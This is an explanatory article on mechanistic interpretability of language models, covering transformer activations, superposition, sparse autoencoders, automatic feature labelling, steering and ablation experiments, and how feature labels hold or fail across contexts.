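# Feature-level and context-dependent explanations of how language models behave

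## What is being explained, and where context enters

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers inside the network, so the people who build a model can state exactly which calculation it performs without knowing why that calculation yields a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for the reason in the network's internal computations.

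Researchers often explain a language model's behaviour by picking out small parts of the network and labelling each one according to the texts that make it active. For example, they might call a part that responds to texts about coffee "the coffee feature". The explanation then lists the labelled parts that were active. Researchers are increasingly studying how well these labels remain accurate in different contexts, because a part's activity, its effects and perhaps even its meaning can change with the rest of the text.

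### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, names ChatGPT and Claude as assistants built on this design. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the token's list and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running list the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. An activation is the set of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token of one input.

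Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer changes a token's stream h in two moves:

h′ = h + Attention(h and the streams of earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention carries information from one token to another. An attention head multiplies the current token's stream by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the streams of that token and all earlier ones by two other matrices to get keys and values. It scores each key against the query, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. It then multiplies this average by another learned matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream. Many heads do this in parallel.

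The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block handles one token at a time. It expands the stream into a list of numbers that is typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the list back to its original length. The original transformer used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next, and then turns these scores into probabilities.

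Earlier text can affect how a transformer processes a token only through attention. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers could predict the next token only from the present one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". With attention, the same token can have a different stream in every text. In the MLP, each entry in the long list is a nonlinear function of a sum over the whole stream, so whether one piece of information affects that entry depends on what else is in the sum. "Context" therefore covers both the text before a token and everything else active in the model while it processes that token.

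### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses the same definition, but notes that the word can refer to one dimension of any activation. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, a set of proportions across many coordinates. Multiplying it with an activation entry by entry and adding up the products gives a number for how strongly that direction is present.

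To call a neuron or direction a feature is to claim that it stands for something or does a particular job. According to Barez and colleagues, labelling a neuron "blue" would be justified if its activation were large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if changing the activation moved the model's output towards or away from blue-related things. Their definition of a feature also includes curved surfaces in the space of activations. Few neurons fit such a description, since many respond to several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis, superposition, is that this happens because networks encode more features than they have dimensions. Researchers have shifted their attention to directions, which they now find mostly with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A unit of this dictionary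 is called a latent, and it is only a candidate feature, even if someone has labelled it.

Researchers test whether a part of a model affects its behavior by ablating it, which means removing the part's contribution and measuring what changes, usually in logits. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, list several ways to do this: set the part to zero, replace it with noise, or insert the value it takes on a minimally altered text with a different answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applied ablation to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences where the right continuation is one of two names. It tested ten latents that each respond to a particular name. Removing one of them reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits when the latent's own name was the answer, and by almost nothing otherwise. Removing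 fifteen latents together reduced the average lead from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still got 98.4% of the sentences right, so these latents contribute to the answer but the model largely doesn't need them.

To steer a model, a researcher adds a direction to its activations, or strengthens a latent, and watches the output. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) recounts the best-known case, in which researchers at Anthropic pushed the company's model Claude along a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction until it talked of nothing else and identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod also points out that effects this visible involve raising a feature to levels it would not usually reach. This makes the demonstration weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary text.

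### Two explanations of one output

Suppose a model processes "She can't stand coffee, so the waiter brought her a cup of" and continues with "tea", and its coffee feature is active at the time. "The coffee feature was active" is a true statement about how the output came about, but it would be just as true if the sentence had begun "She loves coffee" and the model had continued with "coffee". The label leaves out how the parts of the sentence are arranged. The negation applies to coffee, "so" ties the dislike to the order, and "cup" suggests a hot drink. The fuller explanation would be that these parts, in this arrangement, produced the output.

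Fuller explanations exist for real models. Grindrod describes one for the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". Features for capitals and for states became active, then a feature for Texas, which raised the score of "Austin". That account relies heavily on both the labels and the order of influence, in which Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas together with the request for a capital leads to Austin.

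If a feature had the same effect wherever it was active, a short explanation of it would lose little, and readers could work out the combined effect of several features from a list of their labels and strengths. Whether features behave this way depends on the network. Saying that a feature's effect "depends on context" can also mean several things.

### Three questions about context

An explanation of part of a model can cover when the part is active, what it does once active, and what it stands for. A label such as "coffee" tends to cover all three at once, though context can affect any one of them without affecting the others.

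A feature's activity often should depend on context. Barez and colleagues give the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on the surrounding sentence. A feature for financial institutions should be active in some of those sentences and inactive in the rest. The label is inadequate when the feature is also active in texts that the label does not cover, for example if a supposed coffee feature responded to coffee in recipes and to something unrelated in legal contracts.

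A separate difficulty is that a latent with a fixed direction need not have a fixed effect, as Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. Removing the latent subtracts its strength times its direction from the activation at its own layer. That change then passes through all the later attention and MLP blocks, where its effect also depends on the rest of the text, before reaching the logits. They contrast a feature for Paris, which one might expect to favour similar outputs in any text, with a feature that supports copying. The copying feature acts on whatever word the text supplies, so it can favour a different output each time, even if its label correctly describes when it is active.

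As for what a part stands for, imagine a story in which two characters agree that "coffee" will mean cash. A part of the model might be active at every mention of the word, as before, and might raise the scores of the same next words, as before. It would nonetheless now carry information about money changing hands. (Whether a part could have a meaning of its own in the first place, or has one only through its relations to other parts, is what atomists and holists in philosophy disagree about.)

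Experiments can easily confuse when a part of a model is active with what it does once active. The name latents in GPT-2 had next to no effect on sentences with other answers, and the simplest explanation would be that they were barely active there. If so, the result is evidence about when they are active, but not about what they do then. To learn what a part does once active, researchers need to hold its activity fixed while changing its surroundings.

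### A part with no single effect

Two artificial parts, a and b, are enough to show what can happen. Each is either 1 (active) or 0 (removed). Let the output be

f = ReLU(a + b − 1).

A single neuron computes this, with a weight of 1 on each input and a constant of −1. When a = 1, removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0 if b = 1, but leaves it at 0 if b = 0.

Now let f be |a − b|, which two ReLU neurons can compute together. Suppose a is 1 and removing it sets it to 0. This lowers the output from 1 to 0 when b = 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when b = 1.

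A standard quantity measures this dependence. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define it for any pair of inputs to a network, and for two parts with nothing else present it is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

This is the interaction term. It can be regrouped as [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)], which is what a contributes when b is present minus what a contributes when b is absent. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) interprets the term this way. The term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the first function and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for the second. The table adds two functions for comparison, a plain sum and a sum capped at 1.

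| Output f | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Removing a when b = 0 | Removing a when b = 1 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Absolute difference of a and b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Smaller of a + b and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In every row, a has an exact definition and an exact value and can be removed cleanly, but "the effect of a" is a single number only in the first row. Averaging does not solve this, because if b is active half the time, removing a from the absolute difference changes the output every time, yet the average change is zero. Similar cases occur in ordinary language. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention negation, where a model that judges a sentence's sentiment should show an interaction between "not" and "good".

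*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) describes the parts as complementary when the term is positive and redundant when it is negative. "Redundant" fits the capped sum, where either part alone is enough, but it doesn't fully describe the absolute difference, where each part cancels the other. Redundancy also complicates ablation. When both parts of the capped sum are active, removing either one changes nothing, so their effect is visible only when both are removed. Chen and colleagues call the second row of the table an AND gate and the last an OR gate, and report that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths for the same function.

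*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The logit for the right name is 2.57 higher than the logit for the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. Testing one head at a time would therefore have badly understated the effect of the whole group.

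Interaction can itself depend on context. Adding a third part c to the first toy function gives f = ReLU(a + b + c − 2). The interaction between a and b is zero when c = 0, and 1 again when c = 1. A similar pattern appears in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which removed a model's two leading French latents separately and together. On French text, in some layers, removing both raised the prediction error by more than the sum of the two separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect roughly equalled the sum of the separate effects. The Japanese result is weak evidence, since the latents had almost no effect there. Spanish is the better comparison because the effects on it were large in some layers.

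On any one text, interactions between features are often small. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed hundreds of random combinations of the sixteen most active latents at one point in a prompt, and checked how well a plain sum of the latents' separate effects predicted the outcome. Across 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the sum always left something unexplained, but in many of them not much. For subject–verb agreement in the openly released model Mistral-7B, the unexplained share of the variation was typically about 2%. This supports explaining a single output by adding up the contributions of its features. It doesn't show whether those contributions carry over to other texts, because Ma and colleagues fitted the effects separately for each prompt and held everything else in the model's activation fixed.

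## How single neurons and features are found and labelled

### Reading a neuron from its strongest examples

The simplest way to label a neuron is to look at what makes it most active. A researcher runs the model over a large collection of texts, records the neuron's value at every token, and reads the excerpts where it was highest. If nearly all of them are about coffee, the neuron gets the label "coffee". *Network Dissection*, a 2017 project by Bau and colleagues, did something similar for image-recognition networks by comparing the parts of a picture where a neuron was active with the parts that people had marked as showing an object or texture. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count *Network Dissection* among the key works on explaining neurons automatically.

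However, the strongest examples can mislead. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) notes that many neurons appear to respond to a single subject in the top excerpts, but weaker activations show that they respond to several.

### Linear probes

A linear probe works the other way round, starting from a concept and looking for a direction that tracks it. The researcher collects some texts that contain the concept and some that don't, saves the model's activation h for each token, and fits a vector w so that

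p = sigmoid(w · h)

is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting minimises the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, use this form. They also use an even simpler method, which takes the average activation of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones.

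Probes can detect quite specific information. The tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) include deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a tweet is happy. Success is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

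A good probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but the model may not use it. In AxBench, probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the model write about it. A likely reason is that the weights that best detect a signal also have to cancel other signals that overlap with it, so they may not point in the signal's own direction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites brain-imaging research to make a related point about the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, the half that detects features. Probes can also only find concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for.

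### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call a neuron or latent with a single subject monosemantic.

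On the superposition hypothesis, a network fits in more features than it has neurons by giving each one its own mixture of neurons and letting the mixtures overlap. Three features can share two neurons, for example, if their directions are evenly spaced around a circle:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying an activation by each direction gives a reading for each feature. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and their readings are both 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are rarely active at the same time. The first neuron's value depends on all three features, so that value alone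 is weak evidence of which one is present.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, showed that superposition can arise during training if the useful features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most of the data. Bricken and colleagues later found that superposition isn't the only cause of polysemantic neurons. In their example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with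 two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. For this reason, their attempts to train language models with neurons that each had one meaning failed, and they turned to decomposing activations after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations saved from a finished model. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each latent from the activation x. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths:

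fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here wᵢ is the set of weights that detects latent i, dᵢ is its direction, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training sets all of them. The number of latents, M, is usually much larger than the number of entries in x, so the same activation has many possible reconstructions. Training chooses among them by minimising the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

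The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the latents' strengths, which favours dictionaries that can rebuild each activation from a few latents. Training could lower this penalty without using fewer latents by making the strengths very small and the directions very long. To prevent this, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each strength by the length of its direction before adding it to the penalty.

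In a small example, the activation has two entries, x = (2.6, 0.8), and the dictionary has three latents, with all the constants equal to zero.

| Latent | Detecting weights w | w · x | Strength f | Direction d | f times d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) |

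The last column adds up to (2.6, 0.8), so two latents rebuild the activation exactly. If their labels were "coffee" and "negation", a researcher would describe the activation as two parts coffee and one part negation. The weights that detect latent 1 differ from its direction because they have to cancel latent 2's contribution to the first coordinate.

The L1 penalty can favour latent strengths that are too low. With λ = 0.5, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the strengths were 1.9 and 0.9, the rebuilt activation would be (2.44, 0.72), the squared error 0.032 and the total loss 1.432. The less accurate reconstruction has the lower loss because the penalty depends on the strength of the latents as well as their number. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and setting all but the K largest values to zero, which limits the number of active latents to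 K. Another variant, JumpReLU, keeps values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, which many of the later tests rely on.

These objectives don't include human concepts or the model's output, so a dictionary could describe patterns in the text that the model never uses. This lets Bricken and colleagues check whether a latent's effects on the output also fit its label. If they do, the autoencoder's training can't have produced those effects, because it had no access to them.

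### Labelling latents automatically

A trained autoencoder's latents come without labels, and large autoencoders have far too many for people to label, so researchers use a language model. Bricken and colleagues adapted a procedure that Bills and colleagues had published in 2023 for neurons. They showed a language model excerpts in which a latent was active to different degrees and asked it to describe what the latent responds to. They then gave the model the description, without the true activations, and asked it to predict how active the latent would be at each token of some new excerpts. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and true activations, using 60 excerpts of nine tokens, or 540 predictions, per latent.

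The choice of test excerpts affects how precise a description must be to score well. Bills and colleagues mixed the strongest examples with random text. Since most latents are inactive on random text, the predictor mainly had to tell very strong activations from zero, which it could do even with a fairly vague description. Bricken and colleagues drew half of their excerpts from across the latent's full range of activity, so the description also had to account for weaker activations.

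A label can be wrong in two ways. The latent may often be active when the concept is absent (low specificity) or stay inactive when it is present (low sensitivity). An Arabic-script latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* illustrates both. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active. In a random sample of Arabic text, the latent was inactive on the common prefix "al-" five times, and another Arabic latent was active in exactly those places. Sensitivity is harder to measure for abstract concepts because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. Templeton and colleagues largely left it to future work, after checking that their Golden Gate Bridge latent was strongly active on the opening of Wikipedia's article about the bridge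 in several languages.

Some automatic labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separates Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label is "names of researchers and scientific authors". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that automatic labels are based entirely on a latent's activations, so even an accurate label leaves the latent's effects untested.

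### What the Monosemanticity papers found

Bricken and colleagues studied a deliberately simple model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined the dictionary with 4,096 most closely. One of the researchers rated 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Each sample came from a narrow range of activation strength. On a scale where a score above 8 meant "quite interpretable", the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. The rater was an author and the sample was small, but an automated test also favoured latents. A language model was given only the description of a latent or neuron and had to decide whether that latent or neuron made a given next token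 more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also tested whether the latents reflected the trained model or merely its training text. After they randomly shuffled the model's weights, a new autoencoder mostly found latents that responded to single tokens or that they couldn't interpret. To see how much of the model the 4,096 latents covered, they replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. This kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%. They warn that these percentages may overstate how well the method works, since each further gain may require many more latents.

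It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens.

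The latents that did become active were often more abstract than those in the small model. Some responded to the same thing in several languages and in images, even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. Few of them matched a neuron. In a random sample, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

For the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, the researchers held the bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation. They also held a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. The unaltered model had answered "Walk", and the altered one suggested walking across a bridge. Both results fit the latents' labels, although the labels came only from texts that activated the latents and the test prompts normally didn't activate them.

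Even a dictionary with 34 million latents missed some concepts. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. From this pattern, the researchers estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion active latents to get its own latent. The activations may still represent the missing boroughs, because several broader latents together can single out a specific place.

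### Where latents help and where simpler methods do better

In 2025, two large studies compared the usefulness of interpretable latents with that of simpler methods. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts per test, taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope's latents. For detection, each method had to tell texts containing the concept from texts without it, some of which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, each method had to make the model work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. LoRA is a form of further training that takes relatively little compute.

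| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent with the matching published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Latents chosen by their published labels did much worse at detection than counting words did. Most of the gap closed when the researchers instead used labelled examples to choose the latent, so a good part of the problem lay in the labels rather than the dictionary. Steering didn't improve, which shows that a latent that is good at detecting a concept isn't necessarily good at producing it.

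Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training examples. To test this, they trained probes on the 16 or 128 most relevant latents for each of 113 tasks and compared them with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. They found no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. With plentiful data, a researcher choosing the most promising method for each task would have picked latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and would have done slightly worse overall than if latents had not been an option. In a direct comparison using only the final token, probes on latents did better on 2.2% of the tasks.

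One reason for this is that the encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and imperfect reconstruction loses some of the activation's information. Peng and colleagues make this point, and add that prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions.

Jørgensen and Hansen have since improved on earlier results for steering with latents. They matched latents in Gemma 2 with the tags that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, rather than relying on descriptions from a language model. For example, a latent received the tag "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. They kept the best matches, filtered them by a measure of their effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums the results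 came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though they remained below prompting. Dropping the filter made only a modest difference, so matching latents to topics was already enough to find ones with the expected effects. But keeping only the best matches also selects topics for which the dictionary has good latents. The result therefore shows that well-labelled latents can steer a model, but not how often such a latent exists for a topic chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking labels than for running products.

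A few latents can carry a lot of information about a concept, and sparse autoencoders aren't the only way to get them. *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) describes another way to build dictionaries, designed to give more consistent results between training runs. Using only the best one or five units per task, the method came close to the strongest sparse autoencoders on the same 113 language tasks.

Sparse autoencoders have succeeded most clearly on problems where nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues argue that this explains much of the disagreement about them, because detection and steering start with a known concept, whereas sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering one. They describe a study of which properties of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. Hypotheses from a sparse autoencoder were statistically significant more often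 than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and raters found them more helpful. Other researchers used latents to compare two versions of a model and found that the larger one was better at archaic spellings in historical texts. A similar search through human ratings of model answers showed that raters often preferred toxic responses.

An unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work, because researchers can check a discovered concept directly against the data and then set the latent aside. Other methods can also lead to such discoveries. One latent led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels, and they later found that an ordinary probe revealed the same problem. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the latent classified grammaticality considerably more accurately than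 the probe, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

All three comparisons of probing and steering used open models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about dictionaries for the much larger models of 2026.

### The case for explaining a model by its features

A latent can still be a good explanation even if a probe is better at detecting basketball players. The strongest argument for feature-level explanation is that it may be the only practical way to describe a large model. Bricken and colleagues argue that the space of a network's possible internal states grows exponentially with its size, and that nobody can search or list it without splitting it into parts that make sense on their own. Thirty latents that can each be on or off have more than a billion combinations but need only thirty labels. Describing one activation in Claude 3 Sonnet would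 take fewer than 300 entries from a dictionary of millions.

A labelled dictionary can also be reused on any text the model processes, whereas a new probe has to be trained for each new concept. Some latents have counterparts in other models. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, its autoencoder also produced an Arabic latent, and the two latents' activity had a correlation of 0.91.

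Researchers can test a latent's label by changing the latent's activation and checking whether the model's output changes as the label would lead them to expect. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, and on mistakes such as division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. They labelled it "code error". When they raised the latent's activation on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. Raising the activation could have produced nonsense or had no effect, so the made-up error message is evidence for the label.

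Labels make a model searchable. Researchers looking for signs of deception or biased judgement can search millions of descriptions, or pick out the latents whose activations differ most between two sets of outputs, then decide which to examine closely. They can therefore find parts of the model that they would not have thought to probe.

All of these advantages depend on the assumption that a label learned from some inputs holds for others. A language model writes the label after reading a few dozen excerpts, and researchers then apply it to any text. The assumption covers both what the latent responds to and what it does to the output. Bricken and colleagues say a useful dictionary must meet both conditions, and they ask that descriptions hold even for artificial texts unlike the training data. The condition on effects is unusually easy to satisfy in their model because it has only one layer.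 No further attention or MLP blocks stand between a latent and the logits, so a latent's effect is roughly its strength multiplied by a fixed set of weights. They write that there are reasons to expect something similar in a model with dozens of layers, but no "watertight argument".

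## When a label holds in some texts and fails in others

The label a researcher gives a neuron can depend on which collection of texts the researcher searches for the neuron's strongest examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Many neurons seemed to have clear meanings when the researchers searched one collection, but many of those meanings disappeared when they searched another.

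### One neuron with three labels

Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of the 768 coordinates of BERT's final activation a "neuron". They measure these at a special token whose activation researchers often treat as a summary of the whole sentence. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the ones that activated it most began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. The model was the same each time, and any one of these lists alone would have justified a confident label for the neuron.

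To find out how common this was, the researchers searched four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's strongest examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. A neuron's pattern often changed from one collection to another, and the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns. Sets from randomly chosen directions showed patterns about as often as those from neurons, at 82%. A clear pattern in the strongest examples is therefore poor evidence that a model uses a direction. The samples were small, with 25 sets from neurons, 33 from random directions and 29 of random sentences, but the gap between 80% and 14% is too large for sample size to explain.

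This happens partly because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. Suppose an activation has two entries and the neuron is the first. Quora questions about songs lie at (3, 5) and other Quora questions at (1, 5), while Wikipedia sentences with dates lie at (3, −5) and other Wikipedia sentences at (1, −5). The neuron's value is 3 for both the song questions and the sentences with dates, so it doesn't distinguish them. But a search for the highest values finds only song questions in Quora and only sentences with dates in Wikipedia.

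Annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some patterns probably came more from the annotator than from the sentences. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest took up 48% of all the places in the top tens, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing these outliers did not remove the illusion.

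A few directions did keep their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, where chance would produce 1.7%, and for 1.9% in all four collections at once, where chance would produce practically none. The directions that held in all four most often tracked common words such as "can" and "is". The researchers call these global concepts, and distinguish them from concepts that have a direction only within one collection's region and from concepts that form a cluster but have no direction. Because a list of top examples looks much the same in all three cases, they recommend testing every label on several collections.

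### Two errors that strong examples hide

Two ratios measure how far a label suffers from low specificity or low sensitivity. The usual name for the first is precision:

precision = (active tokens that fit the label) / (all active tokens)

sensitivity = (active tokens that fit the label) / (all tokens that fit the label)

Suppose a latent labelled "coffee" is active on 1,000 tokens of a collection. The 100 strongest activations are all about coffee. Of the other 900, 400 are about coffee and 500 come from legal contracts. The collection contains 2,000 tokens about coffee. Precision is 500/1,000, or 50%, and sensitivity is 500/2,000, or 25%. Someone who read only the 20 strongest examples would think the label fit perfectly. They would miss the contracts, which activate the latent more weakly, and the other 1,500 coffee tokens, which don't activate it at all. Reading more examples from the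 full range of activation would eventually reveal the contracts, but no list of activating examples can include the tokens where the latent is inactive.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested early automatic labels, which GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and only on those. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. In a separate test, the neurons had little or no causal role in how the model handled the concept. A label can be useful without meeting the "all and only" standard, however, and these neurons were polysemantic but had only one label each. Huang and colleagues themselves doubted whether neurons were the right units and whether ordinary language was a good medium for explaining them.

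### Measuring what a latent misses

Researchers usually use the label to find or write the texts for a sensitivity test. If the latent is inactive on those texts, either the label or the latent could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by leaving the label out. They collected the ten short excerpts that activated a latent most strongly and sampled five more from the rest, with a preference for stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts similar to these 15 excerpts. The latent's sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated it. In early trials, adding the automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

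The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model. Most latents scored well. The automatic labels of 1,347 latents had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, so these latents would normally count as well understood. But 82 of them (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth.

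Human judges checked whether the new texts resembled the old ones, without knowing where any of them came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent, the judges rated 79% as indistinguishable from its activating excerpts, close to the 83% for real activating excerpts.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of sparse autoencoder. A known cause is absorption, in which a general latent such as "maths" is inactive wherever a narrower one such as "algebra" is active.

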